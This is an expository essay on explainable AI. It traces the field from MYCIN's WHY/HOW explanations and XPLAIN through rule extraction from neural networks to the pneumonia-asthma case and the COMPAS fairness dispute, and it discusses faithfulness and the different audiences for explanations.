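# Explainable AI: its history, its motivations and the case for routine use in applied machine learning

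## What is an explanation of a machine-learning model, and who asks for one?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research on methods for telling people why an AI system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. It began with the expert systems of the 1970s, faded with them after the mid-1980s, and revived with the success of machine learning. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) traces this history and reports that researchers still don't agree on what an explanation is, or what makes one good. People also disagree about whether organisations should routinely explain every model they deploy, which is hard to settle without first saying what an explanation is and who it is for.

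### Models, features and predictions

A machine-learning model is a calculation that turns a description of a case into an output. The description consists of features, which for a loan application might be income, existing debt and payment record. The output is a prediction, such as the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. A training program produces the calculation, rather than a person writing it by hand. The program starts from a general formula with many adjustable numbers, runs it on past cases with known outcomes, and changes the numbers until the predictions fit those outcomes closely.

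Nothing in this procedure makes the numbers, usually called weights, correspond to reasons. A large neural network can contain billions of weights, and a single prediction depends on a great many of them at once. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, note that a printout of every weight and intermediate value is, strictly speaking, a true record of how the output came about, but that nobody could understand or use it for any but trivial problems. Secrecy is therefore only part of the difficulty, since a lender could give an applicant the whole file without helping them understand the decision.

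An invented model, small enough to check by hand, makes the later questions easier to pin down. A lender predicts an applicant's risk of default, in percent, as

risk = 10 + 10L + 10D + 5M + 20LD

Here L is 1 if the applicant has a low income and 0 otherwise, D is 1 for high debt, and M is 1 for a missed payment. LD is L multiplied by D, so the last term adds 20 points only when an applicant has both a low income and high debt. The lender refuses every loan with a risk above 30. An applicant with a low income, high debt and a missed payment has a risk of 55, so the lender refuses the loan.

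This formula is useful because anyone can read it. A reader can compare what any explanation method produces for this applicant with the full calculation, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

The lender's formula is a transparent model, meaning that a person can read and follow its full calculation. Short rule lists and sums of one-feature curves are also transparent. A model that people cannot read directly can instead be given a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, divide the field's techniques into these two groups. They write that organisations often choose an opaque model because it predicts better on their data, takes less human effort to prepare, or comes ready-made. Where the data are well structured and the features meaningful,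 however, readable models can be about as accurate.

Whether a person can read a model depends on its size as much as its type. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict standard called simulatability, under which a person should be able to take the input and the model's numbers and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. The loan formula easily meets this standard, but a weighted sum of ten thousand features does not, even though its form is simple. Lipton argues that an unwieldy model of a supposedly readable type can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

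Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the applicant's 55. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. One way to get a global explanation is to train a small decision tree to imitate a large model and then read the tree. Common local methods are feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in an output, and counterfactual explanation, which states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Liao and Varshney point out that one person may want both scopes at different times. A doctor new to a risk-scoring system, for example, wants an overview first and later wants an explanation of a particular patient's score. But when Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), none reported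 deploying a global method.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. A small tree that imitates a large model, for example, is not perfectly faithful, because it will disagree with the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the word plausibility for how convincing an explanation sounds, and complain that researchers often conflate the two. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation beside it, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

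Jacovi and Goldberg think a human judge cannot simply tell whether an explanation matches the model, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A trial in which people decide better with explanations than without can show that the explanations are useful, but not that they are true. Suppose a program highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights, doubt the odd ones, and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

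Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that anyone will ever produce a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model. Simplifying a model loses information, so the explanation won't match the model on some inputs. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much faithfulness is enough, and in 2020 they had no measure to offer. They are just as wary of models that researchers describe as readable by design, and they think this claim should be tested like any other.

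How faithful an explanation must be surely depends on its use. Sheh and Monteath suggest that a person puzzled by a service robot's detour may need only a plausible explanation. An accident investigator, or an official checking compliance with the law, needs an account of the process that actually produced the decision.

### Four audiences

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. They distinguish six roles around a machine-learning system, from its creators to the people whose data was used to train it. Liao and Varshney list five groups, while *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) adopts a scheme of developers, users, deployers and affected parties, which it finds close to the legal roles in the European Union's AI Act. A technical specification from ISO (2025),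 the international standards body, starts from academia, industry and policy makers. For the question of routine use, the main audiences are developers, people who decide with a model's help, people affected by the decisions, and regulators.

Routine explanation means producing explanations as a standard step for every deployed model, whether or not anyone has reported a problem. That step would differ a good deal between audiences.

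Developers want explanations that help them find faults during development. Data scientists told Bhatt and colleagues that they struggled to see why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop, and whether shifts in the data after release affected the important features. Checks like these can stay inside the organisation. Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations were mainly used this way, by engineers inspecting models before deployment, and that few reached the people affected. Their sample leaned towards members of one industry and non-profit partnership, and it is now seven years old. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, still cites the finding, along with a warning from other researchers that data scientists often over-trust explanation tools.

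A loan officer, doctor or judge must instead decide whether to follow a particular prediction in a particular case. For them, routine explanation would mean an explanation on the screen with every output. Some loan officers in the study by Bhatt and colleagues already had one, which gave scores for each feature. In a loan scenario from Tomsett and colleagues, however, the employee who meets the applicant may only pass on the result of rules that senior staff set, in which case the explanation goes to someone who has no decision to make.

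The applicant wants to know why the lender refused, whether there are grounds to contest the refusal, and what to do next. A change that an affected person can actually make to obtain a different decision is called recourse. In routine use, applicants would receive an explanation on request. Tomsett and colleagues observe that the interests of lender and applicant conflict here, because a lender may fear that applicants who understand the model will game it. Lipton notes that American consumers can game their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which does not improve their ability to repay. Applicants may also want information about intention rather than the model's arithmetic. *Information That Matters* (2024) draws attention to this in its catalogue of what people without technical training want to know about algorithmic decisions. No set of feature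 scores contains that information.

Regulators and auditors want evidence that a model is lawful, fair and safe. They would need documentation that they can inspect after the decision, possibly years later. The financial organisations in the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues had to put every deployed model through an internal audit, and the data scientists saw explanations as one way to show reviewers that a model was sound. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality regulators and auditors expect can conflict with the simplicity end users want, so one document is unlikely to serve both.

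The division into audiences is rough. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that such schemes treat roles as fixed and infer people's needs from their job titles, when an auditor might well want the same fine-grained tools as a developer. Much of what people ask also lies outside the model's calculation. Liao and Varshney describe a bank of more than fifty questions that they and their collaborators built from interviews with twenty designers. Besides "why" and "why not", it has categories for the training data, the system's performance and the proper use of its output. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to 112 questions and finds that most methods still address only the model's outputs. In the usual hand-off it describes, engineers deliver a ranked list of influential features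 and believe they have been transparent, while the managers who receive it want to know whether the data are reliable and what would happen if they intervened.

### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller criticised AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about good explanations, arguing that the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what helps a lay user. Three of the review's findings have become standard references in the field.

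Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, which philosophers call the foil, and they often leave the foil unstated. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected the door to stay closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, a refused loan applicant who asks "why?" may mean "why not approved?", "why not a smaller loan?" or "why me, when my neighbour got one?", and each question needs a different answer. Knowing the foil makes explaining easier. To explain why an image classifier labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, one can point to eight legs instead of six and leave out the eyes and wings.

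Explanations are also selective. Miller cites a story from psychology research about a fatal car crash. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but its full causal chain has over 20 events and 30 causes. People who explain the crash mention only a few. They favour unusual events, such as the victim's decision to take a different route home, and they shift their attention to the other driver's actions when experimenters ask them to sympathise with that driver's family. Selection is unavoidable but not neutral, and a lender that chooses which causes to report has its own interests.

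The third finding is that explanations are social. They are part of a conversation in which the explainer considers what the listener already knows and says no more than the listener needs. Miller argues that if a system explains every decision unprompted, users may need the explanations less and find them more distracting as they get to know the system. This is an inference from research on how people learn, not the result of a trial with a deployed model. Still, it is a reason to doubt that loan officers who see forty applications a day should get an explanation on every screen by default.

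Miller also reports that people find causes more helpful than probabilities, and that a statistical generalisation does not satisfy them unless it comes with a cause. This is awkward for machine learning because training picks out statistical associations, and "applicants with high debt default more often" is one such generalisation. Miller's more troubling remark is that, when the aim is to win a user's trust, persuasion could sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge is the obvious reply. Research on what people accept as an explanation can guide how explanations are presented, but it does not protect users from explanations that are persuasive and false.

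### Lipton's objection

Many researchers use "interpretability" interchangeably with "explainability". Lipton objects that researchers claim in papers that their models are interpretable, even though the word has no settled meaning. Lipton finds several separate goals behind the term: trust, the discovery of causes, confidence that a model will work in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness.

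An explanation can meet one of these goals without meeting the others. If trust means confidence that the model predicts accurately, then accuracy tests are enough and an explanation adds nothing. But a police force might trust a model's crime forecasts and still not trust it to allow for racial bias in the arrest data. Similarly, a model can be easy to read without showing causes. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and weak immunity, so it would be a mistake to read that weight as the effect of the vaccine.

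According to Lipton, these goals all reflect a gap between the score that training improves and the things people care about. An employer wants a hiring model to find productive staff lawfully and ethically, but only productivity is easy to express as a number. People ask for interpretability when they suspect that the number leaves something out. Lipton asks anyone who offers post-hoc explanations to state a specific objective and produce evidence that the explanations achieve it. By that standard, "explain every model" is not yet a testable proposal. Explanations for developers would have to be shown to help find faults, and explanations for loan officers to improve lending decisions. Lipton sets a more demanding condition for explanations given to refused applicants. They must make claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if those claims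 are false. In 2016, Lipton found little published work on interpretability that dealt with contesting decisions.

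## Why did the first expert systems explain themselves?

Expert systems were programs that gave advice in a narrow field, using knowledge that their builders had collected from specialists and usually written as if-then rules. The best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and choose antibiotics. Its explanations began as a tool for programmers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the project, recalls that Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE to help with debugging. It displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule that the program was working on. The team then realised that the same display, in English, would partly explain to a doctor why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis later turned RULE into a command called WHY and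 added another called HOW.

By the time of the retrospective, the team had five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The list combines the needs of a system's builders with those of its users. The team included persuasion on the grounds that doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on a recommendation, so they must understand it and may sometimes need convincing.

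### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

A MYCIN rule had a premise, a conclusion and a number for the strength of the evidence. In one rule, the premise was that an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, the conclusion was that it is *Neisseria*, and the number was 0.8 out of 1, meaning strongly suggestive evidence.

The program worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could conclude something about identity. When a rule needed a fact the program lacked, finding that fact became a new goal, and the program tried more rules or asked the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how the program recorded these steps in a "history tree". Each node held a goal, the rules tried for it, and the reason any rule had failed. To answer WHY, the program moved up the tree from the current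 question to the goal behind it, and to answer HOW, it moved down from a conclusion to the rules or answers that supported it.

Their example begins at the fifteenth question of a consultation: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and lists what it has already established: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). It then prints the rest of Rule 037: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

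When the doctor types WHY again, the reply gives the higher-level reason, which is that the category helps determine the organism's identity through Rule 003. The program has already established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. Under Rule 003, if the organism also shares certain properties with a member of the category, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is that member.

The doctor then goes down the tree and asks HOW the program concluded that the organism is facultative. The reply cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the doctor asks HOW it got the Gram stain, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

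After a consultation, doctors could also type questions in ordinary English. One example asks why the program ruled out streptococcus, a contrastive question of the kind Miller later described. The program found the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and reported that it had never tried that rule, because the rule requires a round organism and this one was a rod. The program could handle typed questions with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns because doctors use a limited vocabulary when discussing infections.

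These explanations were faithful to a degree that later methods have rarely matched. The English text was generated from the rules the program ran, so it always matched them. The exception was the explanation of how the program selected rules. The explanation routines could not read that part of the code, so programmers had to build the knowledge into them by hand.

### What doctors said they wanted

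The MYCIN team assumed from early on that doctors would want explanations, but took almost ten years to ask them. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe report a survey of 146 physicians, conducted around 1980. Of the respondents, 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors who responded from a random sample of 149. Respondents rated their agreement with 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from -2 to +2.

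The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions came first, with an average of 1.42. Portability and availability at any time followed at 1.14. Never making an error in treatment planning scored -0.25, and never making an incorrect diagnosis scored -0.45. Half of the tutorial's participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. They had become more demanding overall, but they ranked their demands in the same order.

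Teach and Shortliffe's survey did not measure how much accuracy doctors would give up for an explanation. Of its 15 statements, "Never make an incorrect diagnosis" demands perfection, which doctors do not expect of their colleagues either, and none was about matching the accuracy of a good specialist. The ratings therefore don't show that doctors would reject a very accurate system because it gives dogmatic advice, as Teach and Shortliffe concluded.

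The sample is another weakness. More than half of the respondents had chosen to attend a course on computing, and the rest worked at or near one university. The results may therefore not generalise to physicians nationally, as noted in a footnote to the chapter. The claim in the chapter's recommendations that there is no reason to expect a nationwide survey to differ much is too strong.

More importantly, the survey measured what doctors said they wanted, not whether explanations helped them. It did not compare how doctors treated patients, real or hypothetical, with and without an explanation. Trials with clinicians that made this comparison came decades later.

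### Why a trace of rules was not enough

The first serious criticism of MYCIN's explanations came from inside the project. William Clancey was building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reports surprise at how little MYCIN's explanation facility could do for a student, since the job had seemed simple with rules that came from experts and a program that could already explain its use of them. The facility could show which rules had led to a conclusion, but not why anyone should believe them.

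Clancey's clearest example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could give the right advice without containing this reason, but a doctor often needs it. Clancey (1981) points out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about its justification. Only a doctor who knows that the harm is stained teeth can weigh it against a life-threatening infection.

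Some of the missing knowledge was implicit in the order in which the program checked things. One rule checked that a patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism. The purpose of this check was to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, though it looks like a medical condition. Another rule established that the patient had meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial, and the system had no record of why the rule's author chose that order. When several rules applied to the same goal, the program tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If a student asked why the program had considered one hypothesis before another, the true answer was sometimes the numbering of the rules. That answer would be faithful to the program but wouldn't help the student learn how to diagnose.

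Adding more detail does not solve the problem, because a causal explanation has no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already understand. For instance, one of MYCIN's rules links steroid treatment to infection with certain bacteria. The rule makes sense once a student hears that steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause disease. Clancey describes a demonstration program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis in this way, as steps in a standard story in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms.

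An explanation can help a student and be wrong. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose. Clancey notes that biologists had discredited this account, though it still helped students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis.

The right amount of detail also depends on the listener. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype in which users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10 and every concept had a complexity score. The program normally mentioned only concepts that scored between the user's rating and two points above it. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones would learn that it raises the calcium in the blood. If the user asked for more detail, the program added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine.

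### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

William Swartout found the same gap in a different program, MIT's Digitalis Therapy Advisor. Digitalis is a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. When the program asked for a patient's calcium level, a doctor could type "why?". The program replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The reply was accurate but gave no medical reason. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares the program to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. The programmers knew why calcium mattered when they wrote the code, but they left the reason out because the code ran just as well without it.

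Swartout's answer was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisory program itself and recorded the reasoning behind it. Its automatic programmer started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller goals until it reached basic operations. It drew on facts about causes, such as the effects of low potassium on the heart, and on general principles of treatment, which were stored separately. Under one of these principles, the dose should be lower when a patient has a finding that can cause a dangerous effect the drug can also cause.

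The automatic programmer searched the facts for matches to this principle and found high calcium and low potassium. Like digitalis, both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a deadly disturbance of rhythm. The automatic programmer then wrote a check for each finding into the advisory program and stored the principle and the facts behind it. If a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could give this causal chain and add that it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the doctor then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity.

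*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) also describes labels that mark who would want to see each step. Doctors would not see the program's internal record-keeping, but a programmer maintaining the system could. This is an early version of the idea that different audiences need different explanations.

XPLAIN's answers are plainly better than the old program's, and Swartout argues for it mainly by comparing the two. But it took a lot of work, because somebody had to write down the medical facts and principles in a form that the automatic programmer could use. In informal trials in 1979, Swartout recorded medical students and fellows as they used the old program and asked questions aloud. XPLAIN still could not clear up some of the misunderstandings that came up, such as one user's uncertainty about whether "stable" kidney function could include function that was abnormal but steady.

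### Extracting rules from neural networks

Neural networks posed a different problem, because they had no hand-written rules to print and no programmer whose reasons a system like XPLAIN could record. By the mid-1990s, researchers had made various attempts to extract rules from trained networks. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classified these attempts and warned that neural networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to explain their outputs.

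Andrews and colleagues distinguished methods that analyse a network's individual units from methods that treat the whole network as a black box. They also proposed four standards for judging the extracted rules. Accuracy is how often the rules are right about new cases. Fidelity is how closely they reproduce the network's behaviour. Consistency is whether networks from different training runs yield rules that give the same answers. Comprehensibility is usually judged by how few and how short the rules are.

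TREPAN is a black-box method from the same period, and the later surrogate models, such as LIME, rest on a similar idea. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe how it builds a decision tree that imitates a network:

1. TREPAN runs every training example through the network and replaces the correct answer with the network's answer. The tree will therefore learn to copy the network, mistakes included.
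2. It starts with a tree of a single node and repeatedly expands the node where there is most to gain. The score for a node is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 40% of cases with 90% agreement scores 0.04. A node that receives only 10% of cases but has 50% agreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.
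3. To choose a test for the node, it looks at no fewer than 1,000 cases. If too few training examples reach the node, it invents more cases that would reach it and asks the network to classify them. An ordinary tree-building program cannot do this, and has to choose its lowest tests from whatever few examples are left.
4. It finds the best test on a single feature and then tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result can be an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
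5. It stops expanding a node when it is confident that the network gives nearly all cases there the same answer. In the experiments it also stopped when the tree had 15 tests.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data. They measured fidelity as the percentage of new cases on which the tree and the network gave the same answer.

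| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where gene activity starts) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests, averaging 10 for protein-coding DNA compared with 155 for C4.5. Surprisingly, training a neural network that people couldn't read and then copying it as a tree produced a better readable tree than C4.5 did.

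The trees are less impressive as explanations of the networks. On promoters, the tree's prediction differed from the network's in about one case in seven, and a user who had only the tree could not tell which cases those were. Craven and Shavlik judged comprehensibility by the size of the trees, without having anyone read them. TREPAN chose each feature's value separately when it generated cases, so it could query the network on combinations of values that never occur in reality.

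A tree can have perfect fidelity in this sense and still leave out part of the model's calculation. In the invented loan model, an applicant's risk exceeds the lender's limit exactly when the applicant has both a low income and high debt. A tree with that one test would agree with the lender on all eight possible kinds of applicant, for a fidelity of 100%, but it would leave out missed payments, which add five points to the risk. The tree may be enough for an applicant who wants to know the outcome, but not for an auditor who wants to know what information the model uses.

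### Why interest faded

Research on explanation slowed in the later 1980s, along with work on the expert systems it depended on. The systems were slow to build and hard to maintain. Clancey reported that people other than its original developers had trouble modifying MYCIN's rules, and companies that bought expert systems had similar trouble. The commercial market shrank towards the end of the decade. Better explanations would have made the systems still more expensive because, as Clancey and Swartout had both shown, such explanations required knowledge that the programs did not otherwise need.

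Developers could not simply transfer explanation facilities such as WHY and HOW to the new learned models, which had no goals or rules to display. Rule extraction continued as a specialty, but machine learning researchers mostly competed on accuracy, where networks had the advantage. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the network was more accurate than the extracted tree on all four tasks, by 1.4 to 3 percentage points. The MYCIN project had produced a survey in which doctors asked for explanations, but no comparable evidence that explanations improved their decisions. Advocates of explanation therefore had little evidence to justify giving up even a few points of accuracy.

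## Why did the demand for explanation return with machine learning?

Researchers usually trace the term "explainable AI" to a military training game. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) used it for a feature of Full Spectrum Command, in which a US Army captain gives orders to about 120 computer-controlled soldiers fighting in a town. After a mission, the player can replay it, click on a soldier and pick a question from a menu, such as what task the soldier's platoon had or whether it had finished. The program fills in the answer from a log of its decisions.

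The program was closer to MYCIN than to machine learning, because programmers had written the soldiers' tactics by hand. Its explanations had the same gap that Clancey and Swartout had found twenty years earlier. It could report that a platoon had to secure the area around a building before assaulting it, but it had no record of the reason for that order.

Early versions also explained what squads and smaller teams were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep captains' attention on their platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that didn't match Army doctrine. Nobody could see the mismatch just by watching the soldiers, so the explanations were a good test of the program. Their removal is an early sign that a system's owner may not want all of it explained.

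Explanation became a large field only after machine learning began to beat other methods at commercially important tasks. In 2012 a neural network with about 60 million weights won ImageNet, a photo-labelling contest, by a wide margin. Within a few years similar networks led in speech recognition and translation. Nobody could follow how these models reached their answers, and researchers soon found image classifiers that had learned shortcuts. Meanwhile banks, hospitals and courts were using statistical models, many of them much simpler, to help make decisions about individuals. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, added a legal reason to ask for explanations.

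### The pneumonia study

The best-known technical argument for explanation comes from a 1990s project. American researchers wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home, where care is cheaper and more comfortable.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 US hospitals in the late 1980s. Each record held 46 facts about the patient, such as age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Each model picked the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, and the team counted how many of those had died. When each model picked about 435 patients, a tenth of the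 test group, nearly every model's selection included at most two who died.

The eight models were within one percentage point of each other on this measure. The neural network was among the best, but Cooper and colleagues pointed out that it was hard to inspect what the network had learned, or to add medical knowledge missing from the training data.

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, gave a fuller account of it two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, scored 0.77. On the 14,199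 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

The neural networks were strong candidates for the project's planned clinical trial. But another method in the comparison produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher. The data supported the rule because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk.

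The researchers concluded that the neural network must have learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have repaired it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and training it again. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

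A tester could have found the asthma problem without inspecting the network, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. But that only works for problems somebody thinks to test for, and here the printed rule drew attention to asthma.

Having a readable model is no guarantee either. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained new models on the same patients, including additive models, which sum one curve per feature. These showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason as asthma. The 1990s team had missed both, although it had readable models to look at. The additive models were also the most accurate of those that Caruana and colleagues compared:

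| Model | AUC on the pneumonia data | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 | No |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct earlier trees' errors) | 0.849 | No |
| Additive model | 0.854 | Yes |
| Additive model with ten pairs of features | 0.858 | Yes |

The story is famous but thinly documented. The 1997 paper mentions neither the asthma rule nor the decision about the trial, so both depend on the account that Caruana and colleagues gave in 2015. The episode also did not persuade everyone to put readability first. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), which Cooper co-wrote, stresses the importance of seeking the highest possible predictive performance.

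In the 1997 paper, however, Cooper and colleagues state their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death when treated in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for patients with asthma. The researchers' data could show who survives with hospital care, but doctors needed to know who would survive without it. No explanation of a model could have supplied the missing data, but the asthma rule was useful because it alerted them to the difference.

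### Learning from models

Researchers also hoped to learn new science from models. If a model predicts deaths from a disease better than existing medical rules, examining it might reveal something about the disease.

In the age curve that Caruana and colleagues obtained, predicted risk was flat up to age 50 and climbed steeply from 66 to 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86. They suggest that the first jump might come from retirement at about 65, which can change people's activity and health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the training. These explanations are reasonable, but somebody would have to test them with other data, because the model only learned which patients died. Caruana and colleagues assume that unreadable models of similar accuracy also contain such jumps, but that nobody notices them.

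The curve for heart rate did not distinguish between rates of 40 and 120. When Caruana and colleagues looked into this, they found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database had a zero for 91% of patients. They call this a surprising aspect of the data, but a note in the 1997 paper had already explained that the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. The curve led them to a fact about record-keeping that they could have learned from the documentation.

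### The dispute over COMPAS

Much of the public pressure for explanation came from a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Some American judges see its scores when they set bail or decide a sentence. In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published an analysis of scores from a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, about 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with about 24% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than black defendants to have received a low score.

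Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the charge of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* defended the tool by a different standard, predictive parity, under which a high score is fair if the black and white defendants who receive it are equally likely to reoffend. Northpointe's researchers found that COMPAS met this standard.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose a tool rates two groups of 100 people, and more people reoffend in group A than in group B.

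| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 40 |
| Rated high risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 50, of whom 30 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 50, of whom 10 reoffend |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 30 of 50, or 60% | 20 of 60, or 33% |

A high rating means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe required. Yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is almost twice as likely to get a high rating as such a person in the other group, which is the kind of harm ProPublica reported. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can in general satisfy both standards. Publishing the formula would not change this, and ProPublica found the disparity without it by comparing the scores with what defendants did later. A 2016 article in The Washington Post described the disagreement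 as, at heart, an ethical question about what fairness means.

ProPublica also objected to Northpointe's refusal to disclose how it calculated the scores, which kept defendants and the public from seeing what might be causing the disparity. The company did tell ProPublica that the formula included factors such as education and employment. It drew the scores from 137 questions, answered by defendants or from criminal records. One was whether a parent had ever been in jail, but none was about race.

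Secrecy made even basic facts hard to establish. The company, by then renamed equivant, complained in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* that researchers had wrongly described the risk model as using 137 inputs. Most of the 137 items, it wrote, concerned a defendant's needs and played no part in predicting risk. A company that keeps its formula secret bears some of the blame for such mistakes. Other researchers found people whose risk scores were surprisingly low given their criminal histories, and could not tell whether the cause was a typing error, a faulty calculation or some other factor in the formula.

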